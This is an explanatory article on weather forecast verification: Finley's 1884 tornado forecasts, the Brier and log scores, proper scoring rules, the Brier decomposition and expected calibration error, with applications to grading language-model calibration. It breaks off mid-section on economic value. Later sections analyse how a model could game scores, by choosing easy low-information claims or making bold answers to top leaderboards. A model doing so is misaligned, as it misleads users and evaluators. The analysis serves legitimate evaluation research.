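# Weather forecast verification and the evaluation of generative model outputs

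## How weather forecasts are graded, and why model text is harder to grade

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what observers later recorded. National weather services began issuing routine forecasts between about 1850 and 1870, and people soon began arguing over how good they were. Meteorologists now verify forecasts to track whether they are improving and to choose between forecasting systems. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also produce statements that may be right or wrong, and these often express some doubt. People who evaluate these models have borrowed much of the meteorologists' vocabulary, especially the term "calibration". How well that vocabulary fits model text depends on whether the text contains what a weather forecast does.

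### Why one wrong forecast proves little

A computer weather forecast estimates the present state of the atmosphere and steps it forward in time. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and have gaps between them, and the errors grow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, in which model runs from almost identical starting states drift apart quickly, and the smaller the initial differences, the faster they grow. In physics-based models, the tiniest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less forecasting time than the one before.

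Researchers have not settled exactly where this puts the limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual figure of two weeks to a 1966 report that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. They then tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Forecasters could not do this in real time, because the adjustment requires knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, so part of the adjustment had probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. In *Distinguishing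 Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model as well as the starting state and got similar improvements from very different combinations of the two. The size of a forecast error is therefore not enough to tell whether bad measurements or a bad model caused it.

Machine-learning models complicate the theory further. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that such models forecast very well but lack the butterfly effect. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the rapid early growth of very small errors is mostly absent. These models do respond to small changes in their starting state, and their forecasts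 lose accuracy over time, so forecasts made without hindsight still contain some error.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) draw the usual conclusion that forecasts should be probabilities, because they reduce uncertainty without eliminating it. One dry day after a 70% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since even a flawless forecaster would see that three times in ten. Judging the forecast probability requires a record of many such days. If rain really does follow 70% of a forecaster's 70% forecasts, and the days are independent, the observed frequency will typically miss 70% by about 14 percentage points after 10 forecasts, close to 5 points after 100, and about 1.4 points after 1,000. Distinguishing a correct 70% forecast from one that should have been 65% therefore takes hundreds of forecast-outcome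 pairs at that one probability.

### Finley's tornadoes

A large sample does not help much if the grader counts the wrong thing. The standard cautionary case dates from 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experiment in tornado forecasting. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs it. From March to May, usually twice a day, the programme classed each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, generally over the next eight hours. Pooled, the results look like this:

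| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley added his 28 correct forecasts of a tornado to his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and divided by the total of 2,803, which gave 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that this involved a "serious fallacy", because it treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

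Finley's percentage doesn't account for the base rate, which is how often the event occurs overall. Here it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. (Meteorologists usually take base rates from the long-run weather record, which they call climatology.) When an event is this rare, most cases are easy, so a forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets a higher percentage than Finley without catching any. The easy cases also obscure Finley's success in predicting tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, about fifteen times the base rate, and he caught 28 of the 51 that observers reported.

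Gilbert corrected the score by subtracting the hits expected by chance. A hundred tornado forecasts scattered at random would have scored about 1.8 hits, and removing these gave a success ratio of 0.216, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm, which gives 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a third method and got 0.142. All three calculations are correct and use the same small table, but their results differ because each weighs misses, false alarms and chance differently.

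A score means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change how good a forecaster looks. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. Human forecasters came within 5°F on 87.3% of the days. That is much better than repeating the previous day's high (55.3%), but only slightly better than averaging two automated forecasts (86.1%). Base rates also make it harder to compare scores across places or seasons. Mason (2008) points out that a given Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1) is more impressive for an event that happens half the time than for one that almost never happens, since forecasters soon learn to give a probability near zero every day for the rare event.

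Pooling Finley's forecasts hid large differences between them. In March, 6 of 43 tornado forecasts came true, compared with 8 of 10 eight-hour tornado forecasts for May. The grading was also unreliable. Finley counted a tornado only if someone reported a funnel cloud clearly inside the district during the forecast period, and he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been tornadoes that nobody saw. The forecasts had also only called conditions "favorable", which Finley chose to read as "there will be a tornado", even though favorable conditions don't always produce one.

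### What makes a forecast good

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

A forecast can easily meet one of these three standards and fail another. If a forecaster privately thinks rain is 70% likely but announces "rain tomorrow", the announcement may well turn out right, but it is inconsistent with the forecaster's judgment. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty in this way "an extreme form of inconsistency". Brooks and Doswell note that consistency is the only one of the three that forecasters fully control, and that outsiders can hardly check it because they have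 no access to the forecaster's judgment. Meteorologists therefore address consistency indirectly with proper scoring rules, which are designed so that forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose online guide is a standard introduction to the field, uses examples to show how a forecast's quality differs from its value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but helps almost nobody. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores badly on most measures, but may be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. At an airport, where unexpected fog is costly, it can make sense to forecast fog too often on purpose.

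Quality itself has several parts, and three of them recur throughout the evaluation of probabilities. Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is how far the observed frequencies differ between cases that received different forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast probabilities are, whatever happens afterwards. An invented example helps to keep them apart. Imagine 400 days with rain on 120 of them, a base rate of 30%, and four forecasters:

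| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rain that followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 120 of 400 days | Calibrated, no resolution, not sharp |
| B | 10% on 300 days, 90% on 100 days | 30 of 300, 90 of 100 | Calibrated, high resolution, sharp |
| C | 0% and 100% on those same days | 30 of 300, 90 of 100 | Sharpest, same resolution as B, not calibrated |
| D | 90% and 10%, the reverse of B | 30 of 300, 90 of 100 | Same resolution and sharpness as B, calibration terrible |

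Anyone who noticed the pattern in Forecaster D's absurd-looking forecasts could reverse them and use them. Nobody can do this with Forecaster A's forecasts, because they never vary. A forecaster needs only a long weather record to be calibrated, and no knowledge of today's weather.

For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration, which means making forecasts as definite as the evidence allows. They support this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew an outcome from a distribution centered on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the current state. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same distribution every time, about 41% wider than the ideal one. Both passed a standard calibration check, which looks at whether outcomes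 land evenly across the forecast distribution, and so did two other forecasters with deliberate biases. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is good, although a good forecaster ought to pass it.

### What a rain forecast specifies

These grading methods all assume that someone has already defined what the forecast predicts. Weather services have done this in some detail for rain. The National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines the probability of precipitation as the chance of at least 0.01 inch of liquid at any given point in the forecast area (generally a county), normally over 12 hours. "This afternoon" means noon to 6 p.m. local standard time. Some other words also have fixed meanings, and "likely" is used only for 60 and 70 percent. In NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014), the meteorologist Jason Samenow explains a 20% chance as measurable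 rain in two of every ten situations like the present one. A rain gauge then shows whether measurable rain fell. Gauges have errors too, but the Joint Working Group notes that verifiers can usually ignore them if they are much smaller than the forecast errors.

A language model might write to a homeowner, "The roof tiles probably date from the 1960s, when many manufacturers used asbestos, so it may be worth having a sample tested." A grader has to decide how many claims this sentence contains, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false. The date of the tiles is one claim. The remark about manufacturers is another, though "many" is vague. The advice at the end is arguably not a claim at all. "Probably" implies a probability but doesn't specify it, and the remark about manufacturers has no hedge. There is also no equivalent of a rain gauge to check the claims against, so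 a person or another model must judge each one, and that grader may be wrong about as often as the model being graded.

A model that fills its answers with common knowledge, such as the presence of asbestos in 1960s building materials, will have a high percentage of correct claims, just as Finley had a high percentage of correct forecasts because most days had no tornado. The weather determines the base rate of tornadoes, but the mix of easy and hard claims in free text depends partly on what the model writes and partly on how the grader divides the text into claims.

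*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) traces the difficulty to a step before scoring. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, but grading requires probabilities for possible states of the world, so someone has to define those states and work out which strings correspond to each. For example, "Built around 1965" and "from the mid-sixties" are different strings with the same meaning. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which several answers to the same question are drawn, a second language model groups those that mean the same thing, and uncertainty is estimated from the group sizes. This measures how much the model's answers disagree with one another, but not whether the largest group is right.

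Researchers can also define probability phrases themselves. The experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a question with four options, then had them choose from ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities. "Likely" meant 60 to 70 percent, very close to the weather service's usage. The fixed options and scale make the model's reply something like a rain forecast, but ordinary replies to users have no such scale.

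### Uncertainty about an event and about a fact

The roof and the rain also differ in that tomorrow's rain has not happened yet, while the year the tiles left the factory is already fixed. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as reducible, through more training data or by letting the model look things up, and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. For instance, an ambiguous question with several valid answers stays ambiguous no matter how much information the model has.

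The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is blurry. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* notes that what people call aleatoric is often whatever they have chosen not to predict. For example, hindsight experiments with GraphCast removed much of the ten-day error by adjusting the starting state, so some of what a forecaster treats as chance on the day is ignorance about present conditions. The distinction still matters in practice, because nobody can look up tomorrow's weather the way they can look up the age of a roof tile.

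The claim that the tiles date from the 1960s is either true or false, and there is no population of identical roofs, so a model's "70% confident" can't be checked against that claim alone. An evaluator instead collects many answers to which the model attached that figure, has each one marked right or wrong, and sees whether about 70% are right. That frequency describes the collection, not any single answer in it. Weather forecasts are similar, because each day's weather also happens only once, and Samenow's "ten situations like it" are also a collection.

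Calibration results depend on which forecasts are graded, and this is their weak point. A weather service issues a forecast every day, and the climate determines the mix of wet and dry days. Gneiting and colleagues note that one form of calibration presupposes a stable climate. Nothing comparable sets the mix of questions for a language model, so whoever writes the test decides how hard it is. A model's answers given with 70% confidence may be right 70% of the time on school geography but far less often on medieval law. A calibration result therefore applies to a model on a particular set of questions, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a very different set.

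Calibration also doesn't show where the number came from. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's stated confidence reflects a habit of style rather than an estimate of its own reliability, and argues that telling the two apart would take stated confidences paired with correctness over many graded answers. Even with that data, calibration alone may not be enough, because a model that always wrote "70%" out of habit and happened to be right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, like forecaster A. To rule this out, the evaluator also has to check resolution, which here means whether answers with high confidence are right more often than answers with low confidence. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, models rated their own uncertainty on a scale. Answers at the two lowest uncertainty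 levels were correct more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as the rating rose. This is good evidence that the ratings carried information, at least on exam questions with an answer key.

Murphy's consistency was hard to check in human forecasters because nobody can read their minds. With a language model, a researcher who has access to the probability it gives each possible next word can compare that with the confidence it states. The two can disagree, and according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, either may be well calibrated while the other is not. Next-word probabilities also depend on phrasing, so they are not a direct equivalent of a forecaster's private judgment. According to *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, neither number is automatically a probability that the model's claim is true.

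## The mathematics of scoring a probability

Scoring a probability forecast of a clearly defined event requires a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a score. Forecasters soon learn the formula and may adapt to it. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather, so a forecaster may end up "playing the system" and announcing something other than what he expects. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

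### Why honesty pays under some scores and not others

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when she reports the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to at least 1952 and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

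For a yes-or-no event, call the probability the forecaster believes q, the probability she reports p, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − y)², and lower is better. She thinks there is a probability q that the event will happen and her score will be (1 − p)², and a probability 1 − q that it won't and her score will be p². On average she therefore expects

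q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't contain p, so nothing she reports can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when she reports q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. (Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version in common use for yes-or-no events is half of that.)

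The absolute error |p − y| looks just as reasonable, but it is improper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is always at one end. A forecaster who thinks rain is more likely than not should report 100%, and one who thinks it less likely than not should report 0%. Here is what a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain can expect from three different reports:

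| Report | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Meteorologists have made this mistake in practice. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson use absolute error as their standard example of an improper score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a "probability score" from 1999 has much the same flaw.

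Counting correct forecasts, as Finley did, is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. If any report above 50% counts as a forecast of rain, the forecaster in the table expects to be right 70% of the time whether she says 51%, 70% or 99%. Reporting her true probability gives her the best expected score, but so does any other report above 50%. The same is true of the accuracy figure in most tests of language models.

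The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and the best possible value is zero. It is also strictly proper. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p = q. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, her Brier score is 0.980. Had she said 0.1%, it would have been 0.998, which is hardly any worse, but her log score (with natural logarithms) would have fallen from −4.6 to −6.9. Had she said 0%, her Brier score would have been 1, while her log score would have been minus infinity, and her average would have stayed there however good her later forecasts were.

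Whether this is a defect depends on what the forecasts are for. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares the forecaster who said 0% to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer bet. Forecasters usually guard against this by never forecasting exactly 0% or 100%. Even without such extremes, the log score is much more sensitive to errors near the ends of the scale. Reporting 45% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and so does reporting 1% when the true probability is 6%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the second error is about twelve times as large as for the first.

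There are infinitely many other proper scores, because any curve that bends upward between 0 and 1 defines one. Each possible report p corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line's height at 0 is the forecaster's score if the event doesn't happen, its height at 1 is her score if it does, and its height at q is her expected score if she believes the probability is q. Each line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the highest line at q is the one that touches the curve there. She therefore does best by reporting q, and the curve's height at q is her best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score arises this way.

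### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A forecaster can't tell from a single average score what to improve. Brier saw this in a set of 85 rain forecasts, where it rained after only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecaster clearly needed to adjust his scale. But Brier added that good agreement between stated and observed probabilities wasn't enough to make forecasts useful, because their usefulness also depended on how often the forecaster could use the extreme categories. In 1973 Murphy expressed both requirements in an equation.

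Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Say that group k contains n_k of the N forecasts, all of them stating p_k, and that the event followed a fraction f_k of them. Let f be the base rate over all N forecasts. Within a group, the outcome is 1 in a fraction f_k of cases and 0 in the rest, so the algebra is the same as before with f_k in place of q:

average Brier score in group k = (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

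The next step is to average this over the groups, weighting each by its size. The f_k average out to f, and the average of their squares is f² plus their variance. The last term therefore averages to f(1 − f) minus the variance of the f_k, and the whole score becomes

Brier score = Σ(n_k/N)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

These three terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The reliability term is confusingly named, because it measures the lack of reliability (that is, of calibration), and a good forecaster wants it to be small. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened, which the forecaster can't change.

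Take a forecaster who has made 100 rain forecasts:

| Forecast | Times issued | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40% |

- Reliability is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.2)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.004.
- Resolution is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.060.
- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240.

The Brier score is 0.004 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.184. Adding up the 100 squared errors directly gives the same answer.

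To judge whether 0.184 is good, meteorologists convert it to a skill score, which is the improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make:

skill score = (baseline score − forecaster's score) / (baseline score − perfect score)

Someone who said 40% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but had no resolution, and would have scored 0.240. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the forecaster's skill is (0.240 − 0.184) / 0.240, or 0.23.

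Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical reading of the terms. If every "80%" is changed to "70%", the share of those days that were actually wet, the Brier score drops by 0.004, from 0.184 to 0.180. That drop is the reliability term. The resolution is the difference between the score for a constant 40% forecast and the score for the corrected forecasts, 0.240 − 0.180 = 0.060. So this forecaster could gain very little by relabelling her forecasts. To do much better, she would have to get better at telling wet days from dry ones.

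Siegert's version also works for other scores, and Bröcker (2009) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts. With the log score (its sign reversed so that lower is better), the same 100 forecasts and outcomes give a reliability term of 0.011, a resolution of 0.128 and an uncertainty of 0.673. The skill score is then 0.17 instead of 0.23.

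The arithmetic is exact only if each group contains a single stated probability. When forecasts can take any value, verifiers usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) shows that two more terms then appear, because forecasts still vary inside each bin. For 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than the Brier score when there were only a few bins. Very narrow bins each contain too few forecasts to give a stable frequency. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) avoids choosing bins by hand. It fits the observed frequencies with a curve that never falls as the stated probability increases, and the fitting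 procedure determines the bins.

### Expected calibration error

People who evaluate language models usually report something close to the reliability term on its own. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size:

ECE = Σ(n_k/N)|p_k − f_k|

For the forecaster above, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so her stated probabilities are off by 4 percentage points on average. This is easier to interpret than a reliability term of 0.004, which probably explains some of ECE's popularity.

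ECE doesn't measure resolution. Someone who says 40% every day has an ECE of zero on these 100 days, and so scores better than the forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.240 for the constant forecast and 0.184 for the other. Calibration alone therefore can't rank forecasters, which *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives as the standard reason for also using strictly proper scores. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which had language models forecast prediction-market questions, reports that models with a low ECE did not always have a low forecasting loss.

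A constant forecast can even get a lower ECE than the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows each probability and reports it exactly will almost never give the same number twice. If the grader groups forecasts by stated value, every group contains one event, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the forecaster's ECE averages about 0.48. Someone who always says 50% has only one group, and over 1,000 events would typically get an ECE of about 0.01. Always saying 51%, which is slightly above the true average, also gives a lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities.

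Wide bins make this effect much smaller, but Hartline and colleagues show that they don't remove the incentive. More generally, they prove that under the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes were. Their own measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a random point, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible splitting points. Under this measure, honest reports have the lowest expected error. It is an improvement for measuring calibration, but it can't replace a Brier score, because they designed it to shrink toward zero as the sample grows for every calibrated forecaster, including one who always states the base rate.

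ECE is also hard to estimate. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), no method can guarantee an accurate estimate from data without assumptions about how forecasts and outcomes are related. The paper proposes comparing events that received similar forecasts, and finds that this tracks the true value better than binning. An ECE figure is therefore hard to interpret without its binning method and sample size, and a small difference between two models' figures may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

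### Proper scores can disagree

Strictly proper scores all agree that the true probabilities are the best possible forecast. They needn't agree about anyone who falls short of that. Consider an event that happens 2% of the time. One forecaster always gives it a 0.01% chance and another always says 10%:

| Constant forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
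| 0.01% | 0.020 | −0.184 |
| 10% | 0.026 | −0.149 |

The first forecaster has the better Brier score, but the second has the better log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that such disagreements persist even with infinitely many forecasts, and that no other ranking method avoids them.

Considering who uses the forecasts helps explain the disagreement. Loveday and colleagues give the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. Other users have different thresholds, depending on what precautions cost them and what they stand to lose. In the table, the true probability is 2%, so only users with thresholds below 2% should take precautions. The forecast of 0.01% misleads users with thresholds between 0.01% and 2%, and the forecast of 10% misleads those with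 thresholds between 2% and 10%.

A proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted total of the losses such users suffer. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, so the forecaster who misleads people over the wider range of thresholds does worse. The log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, so the forecast of 0.01% scores worse. The right score depends on the decisions at stake. MacKay suggests a lopsided score for an earthquake forecaster, which charges a little for each false alarm and a lot for a missed quake. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs that forecaster about a tenth of the usual payment each time. If a quake strikes, the extra penalty is only 2.3 times the usual payment instead of 13.8 times.

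With more than two possible outcomes, scores can disagree for another reason. In one of MacKay's examples, two people forecast a football match that Brazil then wins. One gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. The other gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The second person has the better log score because they gave a higher probability to what happened. The first has the better Brier score because the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. The log score is essentially the only proper score that ignores that division.

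Proper scores agree in some cases. If two forecasters are perfectly calibrated and one has all the other's information and more, Bröcker's results imply that the better-informed one can't do worse on any strictly proper score. Without calibration, this guarantee disappears, because miscalibration may outweigh the better information. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that if the calibration part of the Brier score is small, it is also small under every other proper score that has a bounded penalty. The remaining part, which reflects resolution, can improve under one proper score and get worse under another.

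### Trouble with skill scores and baselines

Turning a proper score into a skill score can make it improper. This usually happens because the baseline is computed from the same outcomes that the forecaster is trying to predict. Suppose a four-day contest has had two dry days and one wet one, and the forecaster thinks rain on the last day is 50% likely. If it rains, the base rate for the contest will be 1/2 and the baseline Brier score will be 0.25. If it stays dry, the base rate will be 1/4 and the baseline score about 0.19. The skill score divides by the baseline, so a given error lowers it more if the day turns out dry. The forecaster therefore maximizes her expected skill score by forecasting 43%, not the 50% she believes.

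This incentive weakens as the record gets longer. After 99 days of which 33 were wet, the best report for the last day is 49.6%, which is close enough to honest for most purposes. Murphy proved in 1973 that the Brier skill score becomes proper in the limit. S. J. Mason argued in 2004 that it was proper without qualification, but Gneiting and Raftery reject this, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson. Taking the base rate from earlier data removes the incentive, because the baseline is then a fixed number, and is also more realistic. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times, so the best constant forecast was 30%, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A forecaster relying on a long-run figure of 20% would have done slightly worse, scoring 0.44 on Brier's doubled scale instead of 0.42.

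The long-run base rate may also be too easy to beat. Siegert examined 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. On a score for numerical forecasts, their resolution was 0.079°C when measured against the average of all the years, but 0.043°C when measured against a simple projection from the previous summer. Nearly half of the apparent resolution therefore came from a pattern that the simple projection also captured.

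A skill score of 1 can also be a misleading standard. It requires a forecaster to say 0% or 100% every time and never be wrong, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues is often impossible because the starting conditions are uncertain. If nobody could have distinguished the 100 days in the worked example better than that forecaster did, her highest possible skill score was 0.060 / 0.240, or 0.25, and her 0.23 was close to it.

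Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that proper scores can't give every unskilled forecast the same mark, so zero skill has no fixed meaning. Their proof covers scores that are simple averages over forecasts, and they suspect that the result holds more widely. Suppose it rains on 40% of days and three people each give the same forecast every day. The one who says 40% gets a Brier score of 0.24, the one who says 50% gets 0.25, and the one who says 10% gets 0.33, though none of them knows anything about any particular day. To reward an honest 40%, the score has to get worse as the forecast moves away from 40%, so it can't be the same for all constant forecasts. A forecaster can therefore show positive skill against random guesses and negative skill against the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast available.

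### What properness assumes

All these results assume that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. Prizes can easily break this assumption. MacKay's mathematics department at York ran a prediction contest for the 2010 World Cup, using the Brier score. Players who are slightly behind near the end of such a contest have a reason to exaggerate, because an honest forecast will probably leave them where they are and a bold one might win. MacKay was in the lead with a few games to go, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his position. A bonus for reaching some threshold score distorts forecasts in the same way. Only a payment proportional to the score preserves the incentive to forecast honestly.

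Luck takes a long time to average out in forecast scores. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. MacKay won in 2010 by 0.002, but he would want a margin of around 0.02 to be confident that the winner was the best forecaster.

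Leaderboards for language models have the same weakness, and their questions often depend on one another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions about US politics whose answers depend largely on an evenly matched election. Suppose the election decides the answers to ten such questions entirely. A model that assigns 50% to every question is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either 0 or 1. Its expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but it has a 50% chance of finishing first with a perfect score. Whether a model would behave like this depends on how its developers trained and selected it, including whether they used a proper score as the training reward.

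Properness also requires a set of possible outcomes that is fixed before the forecaster reports. Brier required his classes to be "mutually exclusive and exhaustive", so that exactly one would happen and the probabilities would add up to 1. "At least 0.01 inch of rain" and "less than 0.01 inch" meet this condition, as do the four options of a multiple-choice question.

Free text breaks this assumption because a model writing a paragraph chooses which claims to make, and so chooses the events on which it will be graded. Suppose it could tell the homeowner either that the roof tiles date from the 1960s, which is 70% likely, or that many old roofs contain asbestos, which is 99% likely. If it states these probabilities honestly, its expected Brier score is 0.21 for the first claim and about 0.01 for the second. The model can't improve its expected score by misstating either probability, but it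 can get a much better one by choosing the second claim, which gives the homeowner less information. A rain forecaster can't do this, because the weather service has already decided that the forecast is about rain.

A question may have no fixed list of answers. "1965" and "before 1970" can both be correct answers to a question about a roof's age, so their probabilities needn't add up to 1. Scoring rules for text have to group or compare such answers before applying the mathematics. If an evaluator instead picks one claim in advance and asks the model how likely it is to be true, the event is fixed and the Brier score is strictly proper for that claim.

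The proofs treat the recorded outcome as the real one, so they don't account for the grader's mistakes. Suppose a claim is 95% likely to be true and the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random. The chance that the grader marks the claim correct is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, so a model would get its best expected Brier score by reporting 86% instead of 95%.

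## When to answer and when to decline

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. Meteorologists deal with this using the cost-loss model, which describes a user of forecasts by two numbers. Suppose frost would cost a fruit grower a loss L, and she can prevent the damage by paying C to heat her orchard. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing costs her pL on average, while heating costs C whatever happens. She should therefore heat when pL > C, or

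p > C/L

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a user whose protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, and who should act on any probability above 10%. A grower in that position might have a neighbor whose heating costs half the possible loss, and who should act only above 50%. When the forecast probability of frost is 30%, the grower rightly wants a warning and the neighbor rightly doesn't. A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" has to choose one threshold for everybody.

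### What a forecast is worth to different users

Relative economic value (Palmer and Richardson call it potential economic value) measures how much a forecast saves a particular user. The baseline is someone who knows only the base rate, and so protects every day or never. Value is the saving over that baseline, as a fraction of what a perfect forecast would save:

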